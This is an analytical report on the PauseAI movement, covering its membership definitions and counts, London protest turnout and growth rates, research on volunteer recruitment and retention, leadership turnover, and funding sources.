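The easiest way to join PauseAI is to sign up on its Discord server or fill in a form on its website, both of which are free and take a few minutes. In an older, undated list of its teams, PauseAI said that over 1,500 people were on the server. Volunteers on the onboarding team host a welcome call every two weeks and write to newcomers. PauseAI asks these volunteers for two to five hours a week for at least three months.

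The federation's rules also require every chapter member to sign a code of conduct, which PauseAI's leaders say they use to make clear who is a member. Signing is free, and it gives a chapter grounds to expel anyone who breaks the rules. It also gives the chapter a list of people who have accepted them, though the list doesn't show who still comes to meetings.

PauseAI France also has members who pay dues. Payment is the most demanding way to belong because people have to keep doing it.

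### Open sign-up and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Anyone can join PauseAI's public Discord server. The suspect in the April 2026 attack on Altman's home had an account there, but PauseAI denied that he had ever been a member. Goldman's reporting therefore links him to an open channel, not to a chapter or local group.

PauseAI's earlier figures give its denial some support. In September 2025, it claimed over 600 members, less than half the number of people it had reported on the Discord server. The Discord figure is undated, but the gap is large enough to suggest that PauseAI did not count everyone on the server as a member even before the attack gave it a reason not to.

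The suspect posted 34 messages in two years, or about three every two months. Unless the messages were alarming, a volunteer moderator on a server of that size would have had little reason to notice him.

A signed code of conduct probably wouldn't have stopped an attacker, since someone planning a violent crime could sign it anyway. It would have been more useful afterwards, because PauseAI could have checked its list of signatures and said whether he had signed, without anyone having to argue about what "member" means.

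Closing the server to people who haven't signed would have a drawback, because PauseAI first grew through people who found the server by themselves in countries with no group. PauseAI could leave the server open and still avoid much of the confusion by calling people members only once they have signed.

### Legal membership in Britain, Germany and France

PauseAI says national groups typically have their own legal entity, though chapters don't have to register one. If a chapter does register, the people it calls members may not legally be its members.

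PauseAI UK is a company, so under British law its members are the people on its register of members, who can normally vote at its general meetings. Marching or joining a mailing list doesn't put someone on that register. Miller uses "member" much more loosely, writing that new members register every day and that London has more PauseAI members than any other city. These people have signed up online, which gives them no vote in the company. The company had little need of dues at first, because until 2026 it worked as a division of PauseAI Global, which paid all its costs.

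PauseAI Germany received no dues in 2025, so the 101 members it had in January 2026 had either joined for free or joined too recently to have paid. German campaign groups usually register as associations, whose members elect the board unless the statutes provide otherwise. If PauseAI Germany follows this pattern, its members can vote for the board without having paid dues.

French campaign groups usually form associations under a 1901 law that lets each group's statutes set many of its rules, including the dues and who can vote. PauseAI's leaders mentioned the French chapter's paying members in mid-2026 but didn't say how much they pay or mention any voting rights, and paying alone doesn't give members control over the chapter.

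### What dues and votes change

Dues give a chapter some income that doesn't depend on a grant, though the amount may be small. If a hundred members each paid a hypothetical €30 a year, the chapter would have €3,000, enough for flyers and train tickets but not for an organizer's salary.

Dues may be a better way to count members than a list of signatures, because people who lose interest eventually stop paying and drop out of the total. This can take a year if members pay annually, and longer if their banks renew the payment automatically. A chapter that published how many members renewed would also give readers a rough measure of retention.

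Voting gives members some power over their chapter's leaders, but not over PauseAI Global. If members elect the chapter's board, the chapter's leaders have to explain their decisions at least once a year.

Both make it harder to join. Even a small fee puts off some students and people in poorer countries, and an employee of an AI company might attend a meeting but not want a record of paying PauseAI. The movement would like to have these people as members. A chapter can reduce the problem by offering free membership to anyone who asks, but this makes its count less reliable.

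A low membership fee also makes a chapter easier to take over, which PauseAI's leaders designed the federation partly to prevent. Suppose 30 of a chapter's hundred members come to its annual meeting. If membership costs €30, 31 newcomers could join for a total of €930 and outvote them. The chapter could make new members wait several months before they vote, but a determined faction could wait that long. The main safeguard would then be PauseAI Global's power to revoke the chapter's licence.

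### The published counts

Published figures for PauseAI range from about 20 people to tens of thousands. The highest comes from *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) in the London newspaper Westminster Extra, which reported without giving a source that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the British campaign within days in September 2026.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
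|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Over 1,500 | People on PauseAI's Discord server | PauseAI |
| September 2025 | Over 600 | Members worldwide, with no definition | PauseAI |
| September 2025 | Over 700 | Signatures on PauseAI's statement | PauseAI |
| January 2026 | 101 | Members of PauseAI Germany | Bundestag |
| February 2026 | About 80 | People at the Brussels training conference, from fifteen countries | PauseAI's leaders |
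| Mid-2026 | About 200 a month | Applications to volunteer, worldwide | PauseAI's leaders |
| Mid-2026 | More than 100 | Paying members of PauseAI France | PauseAI's leaders |
| Mid-2026 | About 20 | British volunteers who give over three hours a month behind the scenes | Miller |
| Mid-2026 | Perhaps 100 | British volunteers who fairly reliably take part when asked | Miller |
| September 2026 | Tens of thousands | People who signed up to the British campaign within days | Foot |

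Almost all of these numbers come from the groups themselves. In a note on a November 2026 roundup of grassroots AI safety groups, Gates warned that most of the groups had written their own entries and that nobody had independently verified the claims. The German figure is probably the most reliable, because it comes from the lobbying register and the authorities can fine an organization for a false entry.

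PauseAI's 200 monthly applications don't show how many active volunteers it has, because that also depends on how many applicants start work and how long they stay. If one in ten became active and stayed for ten months on average, applications would sustain about 200 active volunteers worldwide (200 × 0.1 × 10). If half became active and stayed as long, the figure would be about 1,000.

Foot's figure must include people who did something much easier than apply to volunteer, since at the mid-2026 rate the whole federation would take more than eight years to receive even 20,000 applications. Most of these people had probably signed a petition or joined a mailing list. Still, the surge came after Miller made his estimates, so PauseAI UK may now have more regular volunteers than the table suggests.

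Miller's two British figures are the most useful in the table because they show what people do. The 20 are people who help to run things, and Miller excluded the time they spend at events, so someone who attends every protest but does nothing in between would be among the 100 but not the 20. Some volunteers receive a little money through stipends that PauseAI lets them apply for, so the line between volunteers and staff isn't entirely clear.

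The lower figure, about 100 reliable participants, is far short of PauseAI UK's ambitions. In one scenario it hopes for, each member of Parliament has 20 PauseAI volunteers in their constituency, or 13,000 people across Britain's 650 constituencies. With about 100 participants, at least 550 constituencies would have none.

When a commenter asked how realistic it was for PauseAI UK to reach 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society, Miller put the chance at about 20% with its current funding and staff, and about 50% with ten staff. Miller also redefined a dedicated volunteer as someone who gives five hours a month, now including time at events. That is more hours than under the earlier definition, but they are easier to fill because a single Saturday march could take up most of them.

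How long PauseAI UK would take to reach 10,000 volunteers depends a good deal on how many it starts with. If the number doubled every seven months, it would take a little over five years from 20 volunteers (about nine doublings) and just under four years from 100 (between six and seven doublings).

### Counting emails

Until 2026, PauseAI had no way of tracking how many people took part in its campaigns. Its leaders say Activoice, the group's emailing tool, gave them their first participation numbers. In the campaign about jobs, for example, they estimated that French supporters alone sent more than 1,000 emails.

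Such totals count emails, and the number of people behind them could be much smaller. A thousand emails might come from a hundred people who each wrote to ten politicians. PauseAI could publish the number of different senders instead. If it also published how many of them had taken part in the previous campaign, outsiders could see whether the same people were coming back.

Activoice is also a poor guide to how committed people are, because taking part is so easy. A user may send one email in under a minute and never do anything else, while volunteers who hand out flyers every Saturday may never have used it. PauseAI is setting up a contact database that will log whom it approaches and who responds. Combined with attendance lists, the database could show how many people go on from an email to a meeting.

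### The London protests

Outsiders can check crowd sizes more easily than membership lists. PauseAI UK has protested in London since 2023. Miller told Foot that only Miller and Alistair Stewart, who had organized it, came to the first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office. PauseAI UK dates Miller's first protest to May 2023. Two years later, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

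In June 2025, PauseAI UK returned to DeepMind's office for what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest ever. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* later put the turnout at a few dozen. The protest was part of the first PauseCon, so many of the protesters had probably come from other countries.

PauseAI (2026) said in its press release that more than 300 people marched on 28 February 2026. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and reported that Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, which includes the discussion held after the march. Miller's figure of 300 is the most people present at any one moment, so it can leave out people who left early or came late but were counted in the 500. Miller also said the crowd was too large to see all at once, so even the 300 is uncertain.

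The march of 21 November 2026 went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the crowd at about 1,000. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, also gives a figure close to 1,000, but it quotes a marcher's remarks to international media and may have taken its figure from other outlets too. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, whose reporter interviewed several marchers, gives only "hundreds".

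| Date | Place | Organizers | Reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind | 2 | No figure |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | "Largest ever", no figure | A few dozen (Transformer) |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug) | 300 at the peak (Transformer) |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street | "Largest to date", no figure | Around 1,000 (Mills); close to 1,000 (CiudadCCS); hundreds (Anadolu Agency) |

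None of the reports on the November march explains who counted. The two higher figures could both come from one estimate by the organizers, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. The march was almost certainly PauseAI UK's biggest protest so far, since even 600 people would have been twice the February peak, but the figure of 1,000 is much less certain.

### Is turnout doubling every seven months?

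In mid-2026, Miller said that the size of PauseAI UK's protests had doubled roughly every seven months, and later added that people shouldn't take the exact number seriously. The November march took place after Miller made the estimate, so its turnout can be used to test it.

Turnout grew from 300 at the February march to 1,000 at the November march, 8.7 months later. That is 1.74 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000/300). Dividing 8.7 by 1.74 gives a doubling time of five months. If turnout had doubled every seven months, about 710 people would have come in November.

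Turnout therefore seems to have grown faster than Miller estimated, but the result changes a lot with the figures we choose:

| February | November | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 300, the peak of the joint march | 1,000 | 5.0 months |
| 150, half of the joint march | 1,000 | 3.2 months |
| 500, the whole day | 1,000 | 8.7 months |
| 300, the peak of the joint march | 700, one reading of "hundreds" | 7.1 months |

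The second row matters because PauseAI UK shared the February march with Pull the Plug, while reports name PauseAI UK as the only organizer in November. Miller first said that the two groups were equally represented in February, which would give PauseAI about 150 people. When questioned, Miller called 150 a bit of an underestimate, because PauseAI had received more sign-ups and many people had come for both groups. Pull the Plug can also attract a crowd without PauseAI. Mills reported hundreds of demonstrators when it marched to Downing Street with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on 5 December.

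PauseAI's own turnout therefore probably doubled in three to five months, if 1,000 people did come in November. If turnout that month was closer to 700, the growth between the two marches matches Miller's seven-month doubling time almost exactly.

The doubling time for the whole series depends on the small starting number, so it doesn't settle the question. Growth from two people to 1,000 in 42 months is about nine doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If Stewart had persuaded six more friends to come in 2023, the same calculation would give one every six months.

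Most of the growth in turnout between February and November may have come within a few weeks, perhaps in response to news about the dangers of AI. Miller told Foot that support had grown exponentially for three years, like AI itself, and had then suddenly changed in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported a protest outside Downing Street that month, days after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

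If so, few of the new supporters marched in November. Even if only 20,000 people signed up in September and every marcher was one of them, just 5% of them would have marched. The real share must be lower, because some marchers had been with PauseAI UK for years.

Turnout at a few more protests would help distinguish steady growth from a sudden jump. If turnout doubles every seven months from November's 1,000, PauseAI UK should draw about 2,000 people in June 2027. If it doubles every five months, it should reach that number by April. If the September news caused a single jump, the next march could easily be smaller than November's, even if every regular volunteer stayed.

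## Why volunteers stay or leave

Once the number of active volunteers in a movement has settled, a simple formula links it to recruitment and to how long people stay:

active volunteers = monthly applicants × share who become active × average stay in months

PauseAI receives about 200 applications a month. If 10% of applicants became active and stayed for 12 months on average, that would sustain about 240 active volunteers (200 × 0.1 × 12). If they stayed for 24 months on average, the same number of applications would sustain about 480.

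The 10% and the 12 months are assumptions. None of the pause groups appears to have published a retention rate, so the formula is more useful for comparing ways to grow than for estimating PauseAI's size.

Suppose PauseAI has 240 active volunteers, 20 more become active each month, and one in twelve leaves. It could double its numbers by attracting twice as many applicants or by halving the rate at which people leave, but the first would work faster:

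| Change | After one year | After two years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Twice as many applicants | 396 | 450 | 480 |
| Average stay twice as long | 336 | 394 | 480 |

An organizer who expects AI to become uncontrollable within two years therefore has some reason to put recruitment first, but someone has to welcome the recruits. If each applicant takes half an hour of a volunteer's time, 200 applicants a month would take 100 hours. PauseAI asks its onboarding volunteers for two to five hours a week, so this would require between five and twelve of them. Doubling the number of applicants would double the number of onboarding volunteers needed, while keeping existing members longer would add no onboarding work.

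An average stay can also hide big differences between people. If 15 of each month's 20 new volunteers left after four months and the other five stayed for three years, the average would still be 12 months. The long-stayers would be only a quarter of newcomers but 180 of the 240 people active at any time, so an organizer who judged retention by looking around a meeting would greatly overestimate it. Persuading one more newcomer a month to stay for three years instead of four months would eventually add 32 active volunteers.

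### Why people join

Much of the research that PauseAI's leaders cite is about recruitment. *Social Networks and Social Movements* (Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, 1980) combined fieldwork on a Buddhist movement in the United States with other researchers' findings on various religious and political groups. In almost all of these groups, a large share of members had joined through someone they already knew. The exception was Hare Krishna, which recruited mostly strangers in public places.

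In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, McAdam (1986) studied applications to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Volunteers risked beatings, arrest and murder. Of the applicants he compared, 720 went and 239, about a quarter, withdrew. Nearly all of them strongly supported the cause, but those who went had more experience of civil rights work, belonged to more organizations, and had closer ties to other people who were going.

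PauseAI's leaders use these findings to argue for recruiting through friends and colleagues. The findings also suggest a weakness in PauseAI. Many of its volunteers found it online by themselves and had never campaigned before, so they lack both of the advantages McAdam identified. But handing out flyers is far less dangerous than registering voters in Mississippi was, so friendships and experience may matter less for PauseAI's volunteers.

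Neither study is much evidence of how long people stay. McAdam's applicants decided whether to spend one summer in Mississippi, while a PauseAI volunteer decides every few weeks whether to come to the next meeting. A friend's invitation may get someone to a first meeting but not be enough to keep them coming.

In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), McAdam compared 212 Freedom Summer applicants who had gone with 118 who had withdrawn, and found that those who went had stayed more politically active over the following two decades. The summer may have changed them, or they may have been more committed to begin with. If the summer did change them, giving newcomers a demanding task early could help keep them.

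### What keeps people in a group

*How Organizations Develop Activists* (Han, 2014) comes closer to the problem that PauseAI's organizers face. It compares local chapters that had many active members with similar ones that had few, in two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. Han describes three ways of working. "Lone wolves" do most of the work themselves and rely on their expertise. "Mobilizers" ask as many people as possible to do something easy, such as signing a petition. "Organizers" give people responsibility for part of the work, coach them, and get them to work with one another.

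The highly active chapters both mobilized and organized. They asked large numbers of people for small favours, then trained some of them to lead. Training takes longer at first, since an experienced organizer can usually write a press release faster than teach a beginner to do it, but it gives the chapter a second person who can write one.

Han's comparison doesn't prove that delegating work makes a chapter more active, because a chapter with plenty of capable members also finds it easier to delegate. In *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016), Han addressed part of this problem with three field experiments that randomly assigned people to receive either an ordinary request or one from an organization that had tried to build a relationship with them. The second group was more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings. The experiments are better evidence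 of cause and effect, but they measured particular actions, and someone who attends one meeting may still leave within a year.

Friendships have a more direct effect on how long people stay. McPherson, Popielarz and Drobnic (1992) found in *Social Networks and Organizational Dynamics* that ties to other members lengthened people's stay in voluntary groups, while ties to people outside the group shortened it. A volunteer who joins PauseAI through its Discord server may start with no friends in the group and many outside it who want to spend time on other things.

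Friendships can also make people leave together. In *Organizational Life aboard the Moving Bandwagons*, Sandell (1999) studied the records of a Swedish temperance organization from 1896 to 1937 and found that members were more likely to drop out when people close to them did. A local group of close friends may therefore keep everyone for a long time and then lose most of them in a month.

### How PauseAI tries to keep its volunteers

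PauseAI's leaders say that people tend to stay when they join through "recursive organising", in which each organizer trains others to organize. They attribute this to giving volunteers responsibility for clearly bounded work and trying to make sure they leave meetings with new skills and friends. The organizers Han studied used similar methods. PauseAI's leaders give no retention figures, so they may be generalizing from the volunteers who stayed.

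The onboarding call fits the research fairly well, since a newcomer speaks to another volunteer instead of just receiving a newsletter. The difficulty is giving them something to do afterwards. In 2024, PauseAI had an "Action Portfolio" team whose job was to make it easy for new members to act. In one version of its list of 19 teams from around that time, PauseAI marked this team as "on ice".

PauseAI UK has since tried to solve the same problem with its online platform, Catalyse, which leads volunteers from small tasks to larger projects. New volunteers can start without waiting for an organizer to think of a task for them, which is especially useful in towns with no local group.

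In Han's terms, though, a list of tasks is closer to mobilizing than to organizing, because someone can complete five tasks on Catalyse without getting to know anybody. PauseAI UK would probably keep more people if newcomers to the larger projects worked in small teams with someone experienced. If Catalyse records who completes each task, PauseAI UK could also use it to measure retention and publish the share of people who return for a second task within, say, three months.

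Miller credits social events with keeping people involved "for months and years". One was a September 2025 launch party for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. Miller doesn't say how many of the guests were still active later. The claim is plausible given what McPherson and colleagues found, and parties are cheap to hold, but the people who attend often already have friends in the group.

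PauseAI Global's reorganization may have made it harder to give volunteers responsibility, since they now have fewer chances to run international projects. In late 2024, PauseAI Global had at least 16 teams, nearly all led by volunteers. By March 2026, it had three international volunteer teams, for operations, onboarding and communications. Sixteen teams were probably too many for the number of people available, and volunteers can still take on a lot in their national chapters.

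PauseAI offered an anonymous form for criticism before and after the reorganization. PauseAI could learn from the form why unhappy volunteers leave, but people who have simply lost interest are unlikely to fill it in. A short message to everyone who has missed two months of meetings would reach more of them.

Losing volunteers doesn't seem to be one of the main dangers PauseAI's leaders worry about. In mid-2026, they listed five main ways the movement could fail and proposed warning signs and remedies for each, but burnout was not among them. The five were seeming to favour a pause by the West alone, getting a reputation for opposing technology, drifting from its purpose, becoming associated with violence, and taking money from better projects.

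### PauseCon

PauseCon is PauseAI's most intensive attempt to train volunteers. Miller, whose chapter organized the first one in London in June 2025, said around 60 people attended, slightly more than the other published count. Some had already met politicians and run a small organization for months, while others still felt awkward talking to their families about AI. The volunteers heard from speakers such as the AI safety educator Rob Miles, learned about the technical side of AI regulation, handed out flyers, made social media posts and joined a protest.

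According to Miller, the German volunteers went home with renewed purpose and later organized the statement that 152 professors signed. Another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, was inspired to initiate and fund the next PauseCon, held in Brussels in February 2026.

About 80 people came to Brussels for two days of workshops and a conference at the European Parliament. Within weeks, participants had founded PauseAI Belgium, put on the year's largest AI safety events in Czechia, and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. Several met their own members of the European Parliament to follow up on the conference.

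These are good results for two short events, but they were reported by the organizers, who naturally remember the people who went on to do something. Even if four participants were behind each of the three Brussels projects, that would be only 12 of about 80. The rest may have gone back to useful work in their chapters or stopped volunteering.

People who travel abroad for a training weekend are also unusually committed, so some would have started new projects anyway. PauseAI could learn more by asking everyone who registered for Brussels what they were doing six months later. If a future PauseCon has more applicants than places, PauseAI could draw lots among the suitable applicants and compare those who got a place with those who didn't.

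PauseAI's leaders say that their first team retreat produced no clear results, and that they now decide what an event should achieve before planning it.

### Burnout and despair

Burnout is exhaustion that makes someone unable or unwilling to carry on. For *Fighting Racism, Battling Burnout*, Gorski (2019) interviewed 30 racial justice activists in the United States who had burned out. They described emotional strain, the pressures of their working lives, attacks from opponents, and conflict within their own movement. For *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, Chen and Gorski (2015) interviewed 22 activists and found a "culture of selflessness" that discouraged them from talking about their own well-being.

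Interviews like these show how burnout feels and what people blame for it. They can't show how common burnout is, because the researchers looked for people who had experienced it. They also can't show that infighting causes burnout, because activists who never burned out may have faced just as much infighting.

The pause movement may put extra strain on its volunteers because some expect to die soon if it fails. In October 2026, Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiled Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who has put her degree on hold and volunteers for PauseAI. Rehman thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. "I do cry about it a few times a week," she said.

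Rehman has handed out leaflets, run media campaigns, given talks and helped organize an emergency protest. She hasn't quit, and she believes there is still time to change course. Her case suggests that people can keep working despite great distress if they think the work might succeed. PauseAI's leaders seem to agree, since they try not to leave newcomers with "a problem with nothing to do about it".

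Volunteers who expect an AI catastrophe within two years may work at a pace they couldn't sustain for ten, and some may burn out within months. If the two years pass without disaster, others may conclude that they were wrong and leave. Volunteers who think the danger is serious but don't know when it will come have more reason to pace themselves.

Some of the movement's organizers gave up careers or studies to work for it. *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt*, a September 2026 article in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung, reports that Benjamin Schmidt abandoned a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist. As a computer science student, Schmidt had thought that superhuman AI was at least 50 years away and that other people would deal with it. Fournes left a career in machine learning and worked full time for PauseAI without pay for two years, mostly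 building the French chapter, before PauseAI announced his appointment in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

Few volunteers can afford to work unpaid for two years. Some receive small stipends, but most would need savings or a partner with an income. A volunteer without either may leave to earn rent money, even if they believe strongly in the cause. PauseAI Global's finances add to the uncertainty. After it warned that its money could run out in October 2026, a commenter asked how it was telling this to chapter organizers, who would presumably want to know whether they could rely on it in six months.

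Gates thinks a lack of money can also give grassroots groups a "scarcity mindset", so that they fail to act even when they could achieve something ambitious. If so, a poorly funded group may lose volunteers by giving them too little to do, as well as by overworking its organizers.

Gates founded Humans in Control (HIC), an American grassroots group, in January 2026. HIC reports that Jon Warnow succeeded Gates as executive director on 10 August. Such an early change of leader isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the group found a successor. HIC's paid staff also train volunteer leaders, which should make the group less dependent on any one person as it grows.

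### Why people quit

In *The Social Psychology of Protest*, Klandermans (1997) describes leaving as gradual. People get less out of taking part, their commitment weakens, and then some event, which can be minor, gives them a reason to go. A volunteer who has been bored for months may stop after a cancelled meeting and, when an organizer asks why, mention only the meeting.

Complaints are therefore a useful sign that volunteers may leave, but a poor explanation of why they do. For the same reason, a public quarrel, such as the one between PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, could drive away many half-hearted volunteers at once while the most committed ones stay.

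Some people leave a group but stay with its cause. Downton and Wehr (1998), in *Persistent Pacifism*, interviewed peace activists and separated those who persisted from those who shifted to other causes or dropped out. Those who persisted tended to have fitted activism into their ordinary lives and to have close bonds with other activists. Reichstadter's case is different because he left his role as a PauseAI organizer to help found StopAI, another group in the same movement.

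First-hand accounts of quitting a pause group are scarce, so published stories are mostly about people who stayed. Most people who stop volunteering don't write about it, and reporters usually interview people at protests, who are still active.

### How many leaders have left?

PauseAI's old web pages allow a rough estimate of turnover among its leaders. Four versions of its team list appear in undated test copies of the website, three of which were online by October 2024 and the fourth by November.

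In what is probably the earliest version of its team list, PauseAI named six leaders for six teams. Another version listed ten people leading 16 teams, and the one with the "on ice" team listed eleven people leading 19. The version online by November listed nine people leading 16 teams. The table shows how many of these people still appeared, in any role, in the November 2025 and February 2026 versions of PauseAI's *About Us* page.

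| 2024 list | Leaders named | Still listed in November 2025 | Still listed in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 teams, online by October | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 teams, online by October | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 19 teams, online by October | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 16 teams, online by November | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The four lists contain 17 different names. Seven of these people were still on the page in November 2025 and six in February 2026.

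The simplest estimate of annual turnover is 44%, because four of the nine leaders on the November 2024 list had gone a year later. If the list was already six months old when it appeared online, the annual rate would be about 32%. With so few people, one more departure would raise the 44% to 56%. Even if the nine were a random sample of PauseAI's leaders, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 79%.

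The second comparison covers only about three months, from November 2025 to February 2026. Of the 19 people on the first page, 13 were still on the second, which also listed nine new people. PauseAI changed its chief executive and appointed two new directors in that period, so multiplying the losses by four would greatly exaggerate the normal annual rate of departures.

Leadership changed less in the national chapters than in the central team. The November page named leaders for nine chapters outside the United States, and six of those chapters had the same leaders in February. France had a new leader because Fournes had been promoted, Australia had two new ones, and India was no longer listed. The February page also added leaders in Spain, Sweden, Nigeria and Romania.

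People can stay active after their names disappear from these pages. When PauseAI cut its list of teams, some leaders lost their posts but may have carried on as ordinary volunteers. The page listed De Simone for PauseAI US in November 2025, but by February 2026 it listed only Elmore for the United States. This is weak evidence that De Simone had left.

Comparing versions of PauseAI's team page can also miss departures. Someone can stop working months before anyone updates the website, and a person who left and came back between two versions would appear to have stayed throughout. A later version lists three teams without naming any leaders, so it doesn't show who had stayed or left.

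People also changed jobs without leaving. Fournes led the onboarding and software teams in 2024, the French chapter in 2025 and the whole organization in 2026. Miller led the data science team and later appeared as head of PauseAI UK. Counting these moves as departures would make turnover look much worse, but each move still left a team that needed a new leader.

Leaders were hard to replace because a few people already did so much. On the November 2024 list, four people led 11 of the 16 teams. De Simone led four teams, including the press team, which had its own leader on one of the October lists. PauseAI may have given De Simone the press team because nobody else was available. De Simone was also lobbying Congress for PauseAI US at the time.

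None of this measures turnover among ordinary volunteers, who probably leave more often than leaders do. People usually become leaders after staying for a while, and others notice when a leader stops turning up.

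## Where the money comes from and what it pays for

PauseAI Global's leaders say it has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year. PauseAI US had revenue of $288,319 in 2024. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI Global covered all of that until the end of June 2026.

| Organization | Amount | Period | Known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Under $600,000 in total | 2023 to mid-2026 | A Future of Life Institute grant, individual donors, merchandise |
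| PauseAI US | $288,319 in revenue | 2024 | Individual donors, small grants |
| PauseAI US | $291,500 to $299,000 in planned spending | One year, as budgeted in late 2024 | As above |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year in costs | 2026 | PauseAI Global until June, then its own donors |

PauseAI Global's total presumably includes what it spent on PauseAI UK, so adding the rows would count that money twice. At £100,000 a year, PauseAI UK would have cost about £50,000 in the first half of 2026, more than a tenth of all the money PauseAI Global says it has had available in three years.

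### Checking PauseAI Global's figure

The $600,000 figure comes from a fundraising post that presents PauseAI's low costs as a reason to donate. Donors should be able to check it against the foundation's first annual report. According to PauseAI's legal page, the foundation's first financial year ran from February 2024 to the end of December 2025, and the foundation promised to publish the report within six months of that year's end, by the end of June 2026.

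The report won't match the $600,000 figure exactly, even if both are accurate, because it will leave out 2023, when PauseAI had no legal entity, and 2026, when it had a paid executive team. The listed donations could also total more than $600,000 without contradicting PauseAI's leaders, because they would include money the foundation had received but not yet spent. In mid-2026 PauseAI Global had enough money for about four months and needed at least $25,000 a month, so it probably had around $100,000 left.

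The total may also leave out free advertising. An older PauseAI roadmap lists a Google grant worth $10,000 a month. Google gives these grants as advertising credit, so PauseAI couldn't have used it to pay an organizer. A full year's credit would be worth $120,000, more than half of PauseAI Global's average annual budget.

### Dependence on a few donors

PauseAI US nearly ran out of money in its first year. Elmore said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work and had already given it several small grants, unexpectedly gave it nothing in its main funding round. In November 2024, with only enough money to last until the end of December, PauseAI US appealed for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund. Salaries for its three employees came to $260,000, almost 90% of its annual budget.

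The appeal raised $100,000, enough to cover about four months' costs. Greg Colbourn gave one bitcoin, then worth about $90,000. His gift made up about 90% of the appeal and, if PauseAI US counted all of it as 2024 income, about 31% of that year's revenue.

Tax records can make one man's bitcoin donation to PauseAI US look like a foundation's endorsement. Grantable, a website that compiles American tax filings, lists only one funder for the group, Manifold for Charity, which gave $100,000 in 2024. Manifold for Charity is the charity behind Manifund, and the grant's stated purpose is the title of the appeal. PauseAI US didn't yet have charity status of its own, so Manifund accepted tax-deductible gifts on its behalf for a 5% fee.

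Small donations have brought in much less. PauseAI US raised $6,375 from nine supporters on the donation site Every.org, towards a $10,000 goal for lobbying software. The software would replace the online form the group used for tracking constituents' calls to politicians. At the average gift of about $708, the group would need more than 400 gifts to pay for a year's work.

PauseAI Global's best-known large donor is the Future of Life Institute. When PauseAI announced the institute's grant in September 2025, it didn't disclose the amount, but it advertised for a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French chapters. Its older roadmap had already included a policy director, and it was still raising money for one in mid-2026, so it apparently hasn't filled the post for long, if at all.

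PauseAI UK now accepts donors who want their names kept private. Miller would prefer to publish every donation but says much of the money available to the chapter comes on condition of anonymity. Some donors work for AI companies and fear retaliation, and others fund policy groups that don't want to be linked to protesters.

PauseAI UK asks anyone giving more than £1,000 for their name, email address and country. For gifts above £10,000, it also asks where the money came from, whether the donor is acting for someone else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the gift. These checks should catch an investor who wants PauseAI UK to target a competitor, but outsiders have to trust the board. One of its four members is Miller, whose salary the donations help to pay. Outsiders also can't work out how much of the chapter's income depends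 on one or two people.

### Stipends and small grants

PauseAI Global pays some volunteers a stipend of €175 a month. In a Christmas appeal, PauseAI asked for €21,000 to support at least ten volunteers throughout 2026, and donors promised to match contributions. The stipend is probably based on the Dutch tax-free limit for volunteer payments, which was €2,100 a year in 2025, or €175 a month.

PauseAI says a stipend lets someone who could otherwise spare only a few hours at weekends lead a chapter. That may be true of a student who can drop a weekly café shift. For someone with rent to pay, €175 won't replace much work, since it would come to about €8 an hour if they put in five extra hours a week.

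There's no good evidence yet that stipends keep people active. PauseAI's appeal doesn't include how long earlier recipients stayed or how many hours they worked. As with PauseCon, the fairest comparison would be between recipients and applicants who narrowly missed out.

Some volunteers give up far more than a stipend could cover. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a software developer wrote that they joined PauseAI in early 2026, went to the Brussels conference in February, and quit their job to volunteer full time from March. They said meeting other worried people in person had convinced them they could make a difference. If that's typical, paying for a volunteer's train ticket to a conference may do more to keep them than several months of stipends.

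Volunteers can also apply for small grants for projects such as events or videos. By the time of its older roadmap, PauseAI had given out more than €40,000 in these grants, almost enough to pay ten stipends for two years. Donors can more easily check what a project grant paid for, for instance by asking whether an event took place, but these grants don't help an organizer whose main problem is a lack of time.

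Elmore thought stipends were the wrong approach. When a donor asked in 2024 which of the two organizations to support, she replied that Meindertsma wanted to pay volunteers, while she wanted to hire employees to coordinate volunteers' protests and lobbying. She also criticized PauseAI Global for having no full-time staff and putting volunteers in charge.

PauseAI US budgeted about $87,000 per employee, enough to pay for more than 35 stipends. But 35 people with a little extra time still need someone to answer their questions and notice when they stop turning up. PauseAI Global seems to have reached the same conclusion, since it hired three executives while continuing to pay stipends.

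### Chapters that raise their own money

PauseAI Global now gives new chapters some money to start with and expects them to find their own donors later. A chapter that finds donors can stay open even if PauseAI Global closes, but one that doesn't may lose its organizer, even if it has plenty of volunteers.

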